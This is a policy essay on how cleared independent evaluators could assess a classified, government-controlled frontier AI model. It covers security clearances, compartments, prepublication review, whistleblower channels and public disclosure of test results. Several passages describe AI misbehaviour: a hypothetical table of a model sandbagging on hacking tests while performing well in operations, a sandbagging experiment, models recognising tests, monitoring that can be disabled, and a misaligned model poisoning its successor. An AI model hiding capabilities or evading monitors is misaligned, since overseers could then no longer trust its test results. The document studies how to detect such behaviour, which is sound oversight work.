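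The main legal obstacle is the rule against building up a "cache of cleared employees". Officials could comply with it by giving the reserve real classified work, such as reviewing the secret cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409 or helping to design tests that use secret threat data. The members would then have a current need for access, and the government would get an outside opinion on its tests. The research centres that already have Pentagon contracts could provide the rooms and administer the work.

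A reserve would still face some delays. Members would need separate approval for each compartment, and an unresolved vetting alert can hold up a cleared person who is joining a new contract or special access program. ClearanceJobs reported that contractors have no reliable timetable for resolving these alerts. It would therefore make sense to clear more people than any one test needs, and to have at least two specialists for each important skill.

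At current average processing times, a reserve would need about eight months' notice, and a government planning to take over a frontier model would often have that long to prepare. The SAFE AI Act would allow 18 months before most of it took effect, which is more than twice the average wait for a Top Secret clearance. If officials started hiring promptly, clearance delays would not justify missing the deadline. But Congress would have to add outside groups to the bill if it wanted them cleared in the same period.

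Other measures have dealt with related problems. President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security made it a national security priority to bring skilled foreign AI workers to the United States, but a visa doesn't make its holder eligible for a Top Secret clearance. The pilot for shared classified systems is not specific to AI, and it helps people who already have clearances find somewhere to work.

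### A delay for citizens, an exclusion for most others

For American citizens, the main obstacle is delay, and the government could avoid most of it by preparing early. The clearance system conducts about two million investigations a year, so thirty more applications would add almost nothing to its workload. If officials took over a model and then told evaluators to wait eight months, the wait would mostly result from a decision not to clear anyone beforehand. It would still be long enough to keep outsiders away from the first classified model, and possibly the next two.

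These remedies do little for non-citizens. Faster processing can't help someone who is ineligible for Top Secret. Most permanent residents must wait five years to apply for citizenship, which is a very long time in AI development, and people on temporary visas may wait much longer to become permanent residents. Staff at private evaluators in London remain excluded unless the US and UK governments make an arrangement for them.

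A president could loosen the general limit on clearing non-citizens by executive order, since it comes from an order that President Clinton signed in 1995. A narrow exception for AI evaluators from close allies would be easier to defend than a general one. But the agencies that supplied a model's secret training data could still mark that data as closed to foreigners, and might well insist on doing so.

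Non-citizens could still design tests outside and hand them to cleared colleagues to run. This would preserve some of their expertise, especially for deception tests that contain no secrets. It would work less well when a test produced a strange result. The test's designer would usually read the transcripts, guess what had gone wrong and try a new version the same afternoon. Under this arrangement, the cleared colleague might not be allowed to tell the designer about the strange result at all.

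## Whether cleared evaluators could see enough and stay independent

Even if evaluators got their clearances in time, officials would still control what they saw by deciding what each of them needed to know. Officials could also withdraw access later or block publication of what the evaluators wrote. Private developers have some of the same powers, so the terms for cleared evaluators should be compared with those METR and Apollo Research work under now, not with perfect independence.

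### One question split across three compartments

Suppose officials ask an outside team whether a classified model is hiding its ability to break into computer networks. A wrong answer could do serious damage. *Evaluation Awareness*, a brief from the think tank IAPS, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie decisions about deployment, safeguards and monitoring to risk thresholds that evaluations inform.

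In a hypothetical case, the program keeps its test results, training records and operational logs in separate compartments and approves a different evaluator for each. The findings below are invented.

| Compartment | What its evaluator finds | What that suggests on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | The model completes 12 of 60 hacking tasks | The model is mediocre at hacking |
| Training records | An earlier checkpoint completed 39 of the same 60 tasks | Later training weakened the skill, perhaps deliberately |
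| Operational logs | The model broke into three well-defended networks | The model is good at hacking |

None of these findings would alarm anyone by itself, but together they suggest that the model can do things in service that it fails to do in tests, as it would if it were sandbagging. The full records could also reveal an innocent explanation. Engineers might have removed hacking skills from the copy they sent for testing, or operators might have given the model passwords that the testers didn't have. An evaluator needs access to all three compartments to tell these explanations apart, but one cleared for a single compartment may not know that the other two exist.

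An evaluator with only the test results could ask to retrain the model and see whether its score jumps. In the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging experiment, retraining consistently brought out hidden abilities, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so a jump would not prove that a model had been. Operational logs matter more for agents than for chatbots. Apollo Research (2026) points out that agents choose their own strategies for reaching a goal, which makes their behaviour harder to predict. An evaluator who doesn't know which tools the operators provide will struggle to predict how the model uses them.

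Evidence on other safety questions would be split in the same way. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' security controls and permissions, and the model's alignment. A secret project could easily have a different access list for each. Apollo worries that a misaligned model might try to poison its successor. Checking for that requires records from both models, and officials might have put the two models in separate programs.

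Officials could avoid much of this by defining need-to-know around a claim. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims a developer has made. If the claim were "this model does not underperform on cyber tests", an official could give at least one evaluator access to everything relevant to it, across all compartments. A security officer would probably find that easier to accept than a request to see everything. But whoever writes the claim limits what evaluators can look for. A claim about the model's performance on tests might exclude its use in operations, and nobody would write a claim about a problem they hadn't thought of.

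### What happened to government auditors

Government auditors have run into compartments for decades, despite having far more legal power than any AI evaluator. They can hardly request the records of a program they don't know about, and GAO's *Special Access Programs* (1988) found that the Pentagon could not determine how many such programs it had. The Pentagon kept no complete list, citing security.

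A year later, GAO's *Special Access Programs* (1989) examined about 30 secret weapons programs and found that the Pentagon was generally strengthening its compliance with oversight rules. Eight of its audit and inspection agencies were reviewing such programs, up from two in 1978, but they had trouble getting staff approved promptly. The Air Force and Navy had also failed to send required annual reports to the official who oversaw the programs' security. And they used "carve-out" contracts, which took security inspections of contractors' sites away from the Pentagon's usual inspectors. The number of these contracts grew from 63 in 1971 to 1,061 in 1987. The figures are old, and the Pentagon has since set up a central office for special access programs, so the findings are better evidence of how compartments can fail than of how often they fail now.

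Intelligence agencies were harder to audit. In 2008, about 1,000 GAO analysts held top secret clearances and 73 had access to intelligence information, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Should Not “Categorically” Deny GAO Access to Intelligence*. But even with cleared staff, GAO's head had no legal power to compel agencies to disclose intelligence information, and the CIA generally refused to cooperate. Defence intelligence agencies were somewhat more forthcoming.

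The Pentagon later allowed GAO into its special access programs under certain conditions. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Directive Allows for GAO Access to Intel Programs* quotes them: the nominee needed the right clearance, and the head of the Pentagon's special access office had to agree after consulting the chair and ranking minority member of a defence or intelligence committee. The official still made the decision, but could not refuse without legislators knowing about the request. AI evaluators would benefit from the same consultation rule.

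Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside agencies, have limits too. By law, the Secretary of Defense can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from pursuing an audit that involves intelligence or operational plans if the Secretary decides that national security requires it. The inspector general must then tell Congress.

The surveillance program that President George W. Bush authorised after the September 2001 attacks is probably the best example of compartments damaging a judgement. It began that October, but the NSA's own inspector general learned of it only in August 2002, according to the office's draft history, which leaked in 2013. A joint report published in 2009 by the inspectors general of five agencies described how the White House had relied on a single Justice Department lawyer for the first legal assessment of the program. The department's inspector general called this "extraordinary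 and inappropriate" and found that the lack of review had contributed to factual errors in the analysis. A lone evaluator inside an AI compartment could make a similar mistake, because nobody with access would be able to correct it.

Officials evidently withhold information from overseers even when it isn't secret. GAO's *Special Operations Forces* (2026) describes a Pentagon office that Congress had strengthened to oversee Special Operations Command. The office and the command disagreed about which program information and meetings the office could access, and the office went without some of what it needed. GAO selected its nine sample programs from unclassified ones. Compartments give officials a better reason to withhold information.

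### Losing a clearance, or just losing access

Thomas Egan worked as a labourer at a Navy submarine repair base in Washington State. The Navy denied him a clearance because of past convictions and a former drinking problem, and he lost his job. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of the Navy's decision. The Court said that nobody has a right to a clearance and that courts should be reluctant to second-guess the executive on national security "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise".

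Judges have generally read *Egan* broadly, although some constitutional claims can still go ahead. An evaluator would therefore find it very hard to prove in court that officials had revoked their clearance because of an unwelcome finding.

Contractors' employees have some protection, since they can normally get written reasons and ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. But GAO's *DOD Special Access Programs* warned in 1993 that employees could be denied this due process under new industrial security procedures, because officials would be able to waive them.

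An agency would seldom need to revoke an evaluator's clearance to get rid of them, because it could let their contract end. The evaluator would then no longer have a need-to-know, and their access would stop without an accusation to answer or a decision to appeal. They would stay eligible for a while and could join another classified project if someone sponsored them. For METR or Apollo, losing a contract is probably a more realistic threat than losing a clearance, and it would be harder to challenge because it could look like an ordinary budget decision.

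### Secrecy duties that last for life

The secrecy agreement doesn't end with the contract. In the best-known case, former CIA analyst Frank Snepp published *Decent Interval*, a book about the fall of Saigon, in 1977 without submitting it for review as he had promised. For the purposes of the lawsuit, the government conceded that the book contained no classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court still made him hand over all his profits because he had broken the promise.

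Prepublication review still works on this principle. People with access to intelligence compartments agree to submit for review anything they write that contains or describes compartmented material, or that relates to the activities that produce it. Under the standard form, the government promises an answer within 30 working days, but reviews can take longer. In *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), a federal appeals court upheld the system against a challenge by five former officials.

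Prepublication review is a minor nuisance for most defence engineers, but AI safety researchers make their careers by publishing, often within weeks of a result. Someone who had spent a month testing a classified model for deception might need permission years later to publish a paper on deception in general, if a reviewer could argue that it drew on the classified work. Reviewers are supposed to remove only classified material, but they are more likely to get into trouble for letting a secret through than for deleting something harmless. Some of the best researchers might refuse a clearance for this reason alone, and those who accepted would have a reason to stay on good terms with the reviewers.

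Leakers can go to prison under the Espionage Act, which has no exception for disclosures in the public interest. If an evaluator discovered that a classified model was deceiving its operators, and officials ignored the warning, giving the evidence to a newspaper could be a crime.

### Lawful ways to object

Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, an evaluator working on an intelligence agency's model could report an "urgent concern" to the inspector general. The act covers contractors' employees as well as officials. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the concern seems credible. If it does, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees of Congress. If the inspector general isn't persuaded, the evaluator can approach the committees directly, but must first tell the inspector general and follow the agency's instructions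 for protecting classified information.

Three weeks is quick for the federal government, but it is most of a 30-day test. The definition of an urgent concern may be a bigger obstacle. It includes a serious or flagrant problem, abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity, but excludes differences of opinion about public policy. If a model misled its operators in 2% of tasks, an evaluator might call that a flagrant problem while the agency called it an acceptable risk.

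Agency heads have also failed to pass on complaints. In 2019 the acting Director of National Intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, although the inspector general had found it credible and urgent. The committees received it about three weeks late, after a public dispute. Congress has since given inspectors general sole authority to decide what counts as urgent. But presidents can dismiss inspectors general, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen, including the Pentagon's.

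Contractors' employees are better protected against reprisals than they used to be. Since January 2018, the law has barred intelligence agencies and their contractors from punishing contractors' employees for lawful disclosures. It also bars officials from revoking those employees' clearances in retaliation. Complaints about clearances go to inspectors general and review panels, not to the courts. A separate law protects employees of other defence contractors who tell Congress, GAO or an inspector general about, among other things, "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", a description that would fit a dangerous model fairly well.

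These laws protect individuals but do little for their employers. If a METR researcher reported a problem with a military model to Congress, the Pentagon could not lawfully have the researcher punished for it, but it could still choose another evaluator next time, and the researcher's colleagues would know that.

### How much control companies already have

Private evaluators have few of these legal routes, and the companies they test choose which evaluators to use. Anthropic says its evaluators should have expertise in testing frontier models and hold no equity in the company they evaluate. It aims to close the gap between their understanding of its systems and its own. These are sensible criteria, but Anthropic wrote them and decides who meets them. A week after Anthropic announced this approach, Aswad (2026) asked in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether it would create meaningful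 oversight.

The independence of cleared evaluators would depend largely on the terms of their access. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders, calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with frontier companies, and no payment that depends on their findings. It also calls for each company to host several evaluators, who can say publicly where they disagree with one another or with staff. A government could meet the conditions on money more easily than a company can. But it could not offer full editorial control, because prepublication review rules that out, and evaluators in separate compartments could not even tell one another that they disagreed.

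Private developers have given most outside researchers poor terms. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer of foundation models offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation, and that company policies often discouraged it. The best-placed groups get better terms. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a version of Anthropic's risk report with five passages missing from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR let companies approve which non-public evidence it disclosed but gave them no editorial control. Brundage and colleagues think even the best private assessments lack features that are standard in more established industries.

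### The OpenAI dismissals

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how a company's control over its staff can affect outsiders. At the start of the month, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact for its independent review. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager.

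Korbak and Wang disagree with OpenAI about why it fired them. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) reported Korbak's account that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email, and that she had been given the access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct that clearly broke its information-handling rules, and it did not link the firings to METR or Hugging Face.

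ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believes they were. The researchers' letter says he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or restricting other auditors. OpenAI did not end its work with METR, which it named as one of its four embedded assessors in November. The fear about restrictions is harder to rule out, given the complaints about how little access the assessors got. Even if OpenAI had good reasons for all three dismissals, an employee who watched a guard walk METR's main contact out of the building would probably hesitate to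 answer METR's next question.

In a classified project, the three could have taken their complaint to an inspector general and to Congress, and the law would have forbidden reprisals. At OpenAI they addressed their letter to the company's own safety oversight groups, but they could also publish it, describe their work in public and look for jobs at other AI companies. In a classified project, officials would have had to review the letter before anyone else could read it. If the project had dismissed them for mishandling secrets, they would probably have lost their clearances and been unable to work on any classified model, and officials might have referred the case to prosecutors.

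### The pressures that would change

| | Private model | Classified model |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | The developer | A sponsoring agency, or a cleared developer with official approval |
| What an excluded evaluator loses | Access to one company's models | Possibly access to every classified model |
| Penalty for breaking secrecy | Usually a civil lawsuit | Possibly prison |
| Where to take a complaint | The developer, its board, or the public within the contract's limits | Inspectors general and Congress |
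| Main reason to hide a finding | Competition, liability and reputation | Security, military deadlines and political embarrassment |

Classification would relieve some commercial pressure. Anthropic redacted much of METR's best evidence in November to avoid helping its rivals. A cleared evaluator could show such evidence to a cleared official or legislator without revealing it to rivals, although a contractor that still owned the model might object. A government could also pay evaluators enough that they wouldn't need companies' help. Developers currently supply METR with access to their models and with tokens, the units of text they use to measure and charge for use.

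The greatest new pressure on evaluators would come from the strongest models having only one owner. An evaluator that falls out with OpenAI today can still test models from Anthropic, Google and Meta, and can tell the public about the dispute. Competition helps a little, because a company that drops a respected evaluator looks worse than rivals that keep theirs. If the government controlled all the strongest models, an evaluator without a clearance could test none of them. Even if several agencies were in charge, a revocation by one would count against the person at the others, because they share vetting records.

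Congress could reduce this pressure, since *Egan* leaves room for it to legislate otherwise. It could require an agency to explain to the intelligence committees why it was removing an evaluator, and let the evaluator's organisation immediately send a cleared replacement with the same access. The agency could still suspend someone it suspected of spying, but removing an evaluator would no longer end an inconvenient test.

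## What the public would still learn about test results

An evaluator with a clearance, wide access and a secure contract might still be unable to tell the public much, because officials screen whatever cleared people want to publish. How much the public would lose depends on what it learns now, which is quite a lot about some companies' models but very little about the government's tests of them.

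### A public review of a company's safety case

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the danger from the company's own models. The section on misalignment rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also lists limitations, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Readers can judge each claim separately, which they couldn't do if Anthropic had said only that the risk is low.

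In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe in July. Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the risk report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

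The review's reasons matter more than its conclusion, because limited capability no longer keeps the risk low once the models improve. An official summary could accurately report "low risk" but omit that this finding depends on the models' limited capability.

METR also saw evidence that the public did not. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic admits in the public version of its report that its monitoring misses some use of AI agents and that there are simple ways to disable it. Anthropic left out the specifics to keep them out of search indexes and training data, which seems reasonable. METR read the internal version, and examples missing from the public one led it to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers therefore know that the hidden evidence makes the monitoring look worse, but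 not how much worse.

Anthropic could have kept even that from the public, because it had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's check. Their review was fairly lightweight, since they worked only from the internal report.

METR now puts a short statement about redactions at the top of its assessments of AI companies. In its Frontier Risk Report on four companies, METR said that apart from the redactions noted in the report, nothing important to its conclusions had been removed. In its November assessment of Anthropic's research, METR said the company had redacted most of the best evidence. A reader can reasonably trust the first report's reasoning more than the second's, even without seeing the redacted material. Officials could easily allow a statement like this about a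 classified model, but ordinary secrecy rules don't give evaluators a right to make one.

### Who uses the reports

Other AI companies are among the most attentive readers of published risk reports. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that competitors learn about one another's safety work mainly from what they publish, because sharing details privately is legally and socially difficult. Cotra, who works at METR, often talks to company researchers who read rivals' reports for ideas about alignment training or monitoring. These researchers usually find the reports less useful than they would like because they contain too little detail. If the government ran a single project, fewer competitors would be left to learn from it, but companies building commercial models would lose a source of practical advice.

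Forecasters use the reports too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says METR's November assessment persuaded many people to expect powerful AI sooner, even though parts of it were redacted. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. A similar estimate for a secret government project would interest foreign intelligence services as much as forecasters, so it would be among the harder results to publish.

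Reports also make it easier to recognise an evaluator who is incompetent or too friendly to the company. Cotra wants outside scientists to be able to form their own view of the evidence, even if they have to trust that METR isn't lying about it. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, for example, included an appendix on its methods, though not its prompts or code.

Anthropic surveyed its staff about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research, and its February risk report counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR (2026) found the error in an earlier review, but a reader of Anthropic's summary would probably have missed it. METR thought the survey was weak evidence anyway, and said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if the survey had been the only evidence. It agreed that the risk was very low partly because of its own tests, and partly because nobody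 had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research. If the model were classified, the lack of public reports would show almost nothing, because people who saw it automate a field would be forbidden to say so.

METR and Anthropic disagreed more openly in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers could see which threshold was in dispute and ask Anthropic about it. Outsiders can't debate the government's cyber threshold in the same way because it is secret.

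### What secrecy has already removed

The government may have begun to publish less even about models sold to the public. In June Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote a letter about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test findings on frontier models. He noted that the reports came soon after Executive Order 14409 (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). CAISI later helped produce DualChem, the public chemistry test, but publishing a test doesn't reveal how a particular model performed on it.

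The White House finished its testing framework in August, and Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know the details. Fortune (2026) reported two days later that neither the public nor much of the industry knows which models the framework covers, what the thresholds are, or who the "trusted partners" with early access will be. Some test questions have to stay secret, but there is less obvious reason to withhold a list of the responsible agencies or a description of how a company can appeal.

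The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows how little outsiders can check when officials give no reasons. Five Democratic senators set out the sequence in a 3 August letter to the administration, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). Later accounts described the concern behind the 12 June directive as a narrow jailbreak finding. After the directive, officials and Anthropic negotiated in private for eighteen days, restoring Mythos 5 to a set of trusted partners on 26 June and lifting the controls completely on 30 June. Had the jailbreak been published, an outside evaluator could have tried to reproduce it and said whether it justified shutting off two models worldwide. Without that check, the public had to trust the government's judgement both when the ban began and when it ended.

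The senators asked nine groups of questions, including what the standards are for restricting a model, what the legal basis is, which officials decide, and how a company can contest a decision. Their fourth question was whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking process, and under what legal authority. They also asked how officials record the changes they tell a developer to make, since an informal request by telephone leaves no record to release.

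Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate intelligence committee, and his colleagues sent the Trump administration a letter requesting an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026), which announced the letter, complained of "opaque standards" for judging a model's risk to national security. Democrats were still pressing the White House about the framework in October, so any reply evidently did not settle the matter. If the committee's vice chair has to ask in public how the process works, confidential reporting to Congress is probably not working well either.

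### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

The nonprofit group Protect Democracy tried to get the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from federal agencies. The group's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026), dated 7 August, asked for the complete text, the names of the participants, the terms they had accepted and the legal authority for the process.

Protect Democracy (2026) asked the agencies to hurry. It argued in its complaint that the value of the records "is measured in weeks", because new models were already going through the review. Congress also had to decide by 30 September whether to renew legal protections that the government said it needed for GOLD EAGLE, a related program, and legislators would be voting without knowing how the program worked.

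Agencies have ten days to decide whether to speed up a request. The Office of the National Cyber Director answered on 17 August but did not grant faster processing, rule on a fee waiver or give a date for releasing anything, according to a declaration filed by Protect Democracy (2026). The group appealed the next day.

On 1 September, Protect Democracy sued that office, along with the Commerce and Treasury departments and the White House science office, as its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains. Its *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asked the court to order the agencies to respond faster. Such an order would get the group an earlier answer, but the agencies could still withhold records that the law exempts.

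The group did not sue the NSA, which probably holds the most informative test results. A separate 1959 law lets that agency withhold information about its activities, so a lawsuit against it would have been even harder to win.

### The exemption for classified records

The Freedom of Information Act's first exemption covers records that an executive order allows officials to keep secret in the interest of national defence or foreign policy, if officials have "in fact properly classified" them. The Obama administration's order on classification currently sets the criteria. Agencies must still release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. If a test report contains forty pages of classified transcripts and two pages explaining the method in general terms, a requester can argue for the release of the two pages.

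A requester who is refused can appeal within the agency and then sue. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that judges could not review whether a record was properly classified. Congress changed the law the following year to let judges read the records in private and decide for themselves whether the secrecy is proper. But judges rarely overrule an agency on national security, and they usually accept a sworn explanation of the harm disclosure would cause if it is logical or plausible. An official could probably give a plausible explanation for withholding almost any finding about a military model's weaknesses.

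Officials can also classify a record after someone has asked for it. The Obama administration's order requires them to do this one document at a time, under the direction of a senior official, and only if the information has not already been properly released. An agency can also refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists, known as a Glomar response, if admitting its existence would itself reveal a secret. A requester who asked for safety tests of an unacknowledged model could get this answer whether or not anyone had tested it.

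State control would extend the public's rights in one way, because people could request the controlling agency's own test reports under the Freedom of Information Act. The act applies only to federal agencies, so nobody can use it to demand records from Anthropic or METR. The change might be a real gain for an unclassified model, although exemptions protect companies' confidential commercial information and officials' internal deliberations. For a classified model, the exemption for classified information would remove most of the benefit.

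A public records request for the framework is more likely to succeed than one for the test results. The executive order calls for a classified benchmark, but that doesn't make every document about the process classified. An agency would have to justify withholding the ordinary parts, such as how a company applies and who decides, under some other exemption. The exemption for internal deliberations generally doesn't cover a final policy that officials are already applying.

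### What the Pentagon's weapons testers publish

Some public reporting can continue despite secrecy. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads its independent weapons-testing office, has reported every year on weapons with many classified details. If the director sends Congress a classified annual report, the law requires an unclassified version at the same time.

These public reports have been fairly blunt. The one for fiscal year 2019 counted 873 unresolved deficiencies in the F-35 fighter, 13 of them in the most serious category, and called the accuracy of the gun on one version unacceptable. An enemy could learn something from this, but not how to exploit any of the 873 faults. Taxpayers and legislators could see whether the number was falling from year to year.

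The Pentagon may not move a major weapons program beyond low-rate initial production until the defence committees have received a report from the office's director. In it, the director must assess whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. An AI law could similarly require a report to Congress before an agency gave a model to many more users or allowed it to act with less supervision.

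The public reports became less informative in January 2022, when the office issued its report for fiscal year 2021. For the first time, it also produced a restricted edition marked "controlled unclassified information", a label for material that officials consider sensitive but that does not meet the standard for classification. The office moved details about the performance of the F-35 and other weapons out of the public report and into this edition, which Congress received.

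The change is a warning for AI evaluation because it got round the legal requirement without breaking it. An unclassified report still came out every year, and nobody had to show that publishing the missing details would damage national security. A law for AI testing should therefore specify what the public version of a report must contain. For a state-controlled model, this could include which risks the evaluators tested for, whether they considered their access adequate, their overall conclusion and the number of serious problems still unresolved.

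A reporting requirement would also have to protect the people who write the reports. The 2025 staff cut at the Pentagon's testing office left its reporting duty in place but removed about half the people who did the work. A candid report can still cover less when there are fewer testers.

### State disclosure laws

Several American states now require frontier developers to publish safety information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they deploy a new frontier model, to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers to publish frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. An Illinois law, SB 315, adds annual independent audits from 2028.

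These laws should keep working if the government classifies only its own tests. A company that sells a model in California has to describe its own assessment, whatever the NSA has found. It can't include classified scores, so its report might be reassuring even if a secret government report is not.

A classified version is more difficult. SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect national security or comply with federal law. The developer must describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The description would be similar to METR's statement about its own redactions, and readers might at least learn from it that something about a government version was missing. But SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If the Pentagon's contract forbade the company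 to mention the version at all, the company would probably not have to explain the redaction either.

State laws would have almost no effect on a model that the federal government built and ran itself. States generally can't regulate federal operations unless Congress agrees, and these laws are written for developers, not for agencies that control a model. If a private company built the classified model, its general safety framework would stay public, but readers couldn't check whether it applied to secret work.

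The public wouldn't learn much from accident reports either. In California, these go to the state's emergency services office and are exempt from the state's public records law, so most people will see only anonymised annual totals. State officials would also need clearances to read classified details of an accident. In Illinois, an auditor without a clearance could examine the rest of a developer's business but would have to leave out the secret model. A careful auditor would want to disclose that omission in the report, but federal officials might not allow it.

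### Publishing part of a result

If officials won't publish a whole evaluation, they can publish an unclassified summary, put the secret parts in a classified annex, declassify the evaluation later, or give it only to Congress. They could also combine these options.

| Form | What an outside reader could check | What a reader could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified summary | Whether the conclusion follows from the reasons given, and how it differs from the last one | Whether the summary fairly represents the full report |
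| Public report with a classified annex | The published evidence and reasoning | Whether the annex supports or undermines them |
| Delayed declassification | Most of the evidence, eventually | Anything while the report is still secret |
| Report to Congress alone | At most, whether a required report arrived on time | The findings and the evidence |

A fair summary of METR's October review would have included METR's reasons and its doubts about Anthropic's methods. A worse one would have included only the conclusion that the risk was low. Readers couldn't tell which kind they had, so it matters a great deal who writes the summary. An agency that writes its own can turn a critical report into a favourable one much more easily than an agency that can only delete classified words from the evaluators' summary.

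Even a good summary can take months to appear. The Senate intelligence committee voted in April 2014 to release a summary of its report on the CIA's interrogation program, then argued with the executive branch about redactions until December. The published summary was about 500 pages long and gave the public a detailed account of the CIA's conduct, while the full report of more than 6,700 pages stayed classified. An eight-month delay was tolerable for a program that had already ended, but a frontier developer might release two or three new models in that time.

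A classified annex comes closest to what METR's readers got, which was the criticism without the examples of weak monitoring. This worked because METR could say that the examples made the monitoring look worse. Without such a statement, readers might assume that the annex contained only technical details when it actually contradicted the main text.

Delayed declassification would do more than the other forms to let outsiders check whether evaluators had been right. A ten-year delay is too long for this to affect the model in question, but the Obama administration's order lets officials tie declassification to an event instead of a date. They could declassify a finding when the agency retired the model or fixed the fault. Software companies and security researchers already follow a similar custom, often publishing a flaw about 90 days after reporting it, whether or not there is a fix. Officials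 could fairly object that a method of deceiving the old model might also work on a successor with similar training, so the finding would have to stay secret longer.

Reporting test results only to Congress protects secrets best, but the public learns the least from it. Legislators can still act on the results by holding closed hearings or cutting a program's budget, but they may have trouble warning anyone else. In 2011 Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall said publicly that the government was relying on a secret interpretation of the Patriot Act, a surveillance law, and that Americans would be angry when they learned of it. Secrecy rules prevented them from saying what it was. The public found out two years later, when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents showing that the NSA was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The senators had been right, but in 2011 the public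 had no way to check their claim.

A short statement agreed in advance would improve all four forms. Before testing began, officials could approve a few sentences for the evaluator to choose from at the end. The options might be that nothing withheld was important to the conclusion, that the withheld evidence made the risk look higher, or that the evaluator had not had enough access to judge. Officials would have little reason to hold up the chosen sentence for review, because they would already have cleared it. An enemy who read the second option would learn that the model had some unpublished weakness, which is a real drawback, but would still have to find the weakness.
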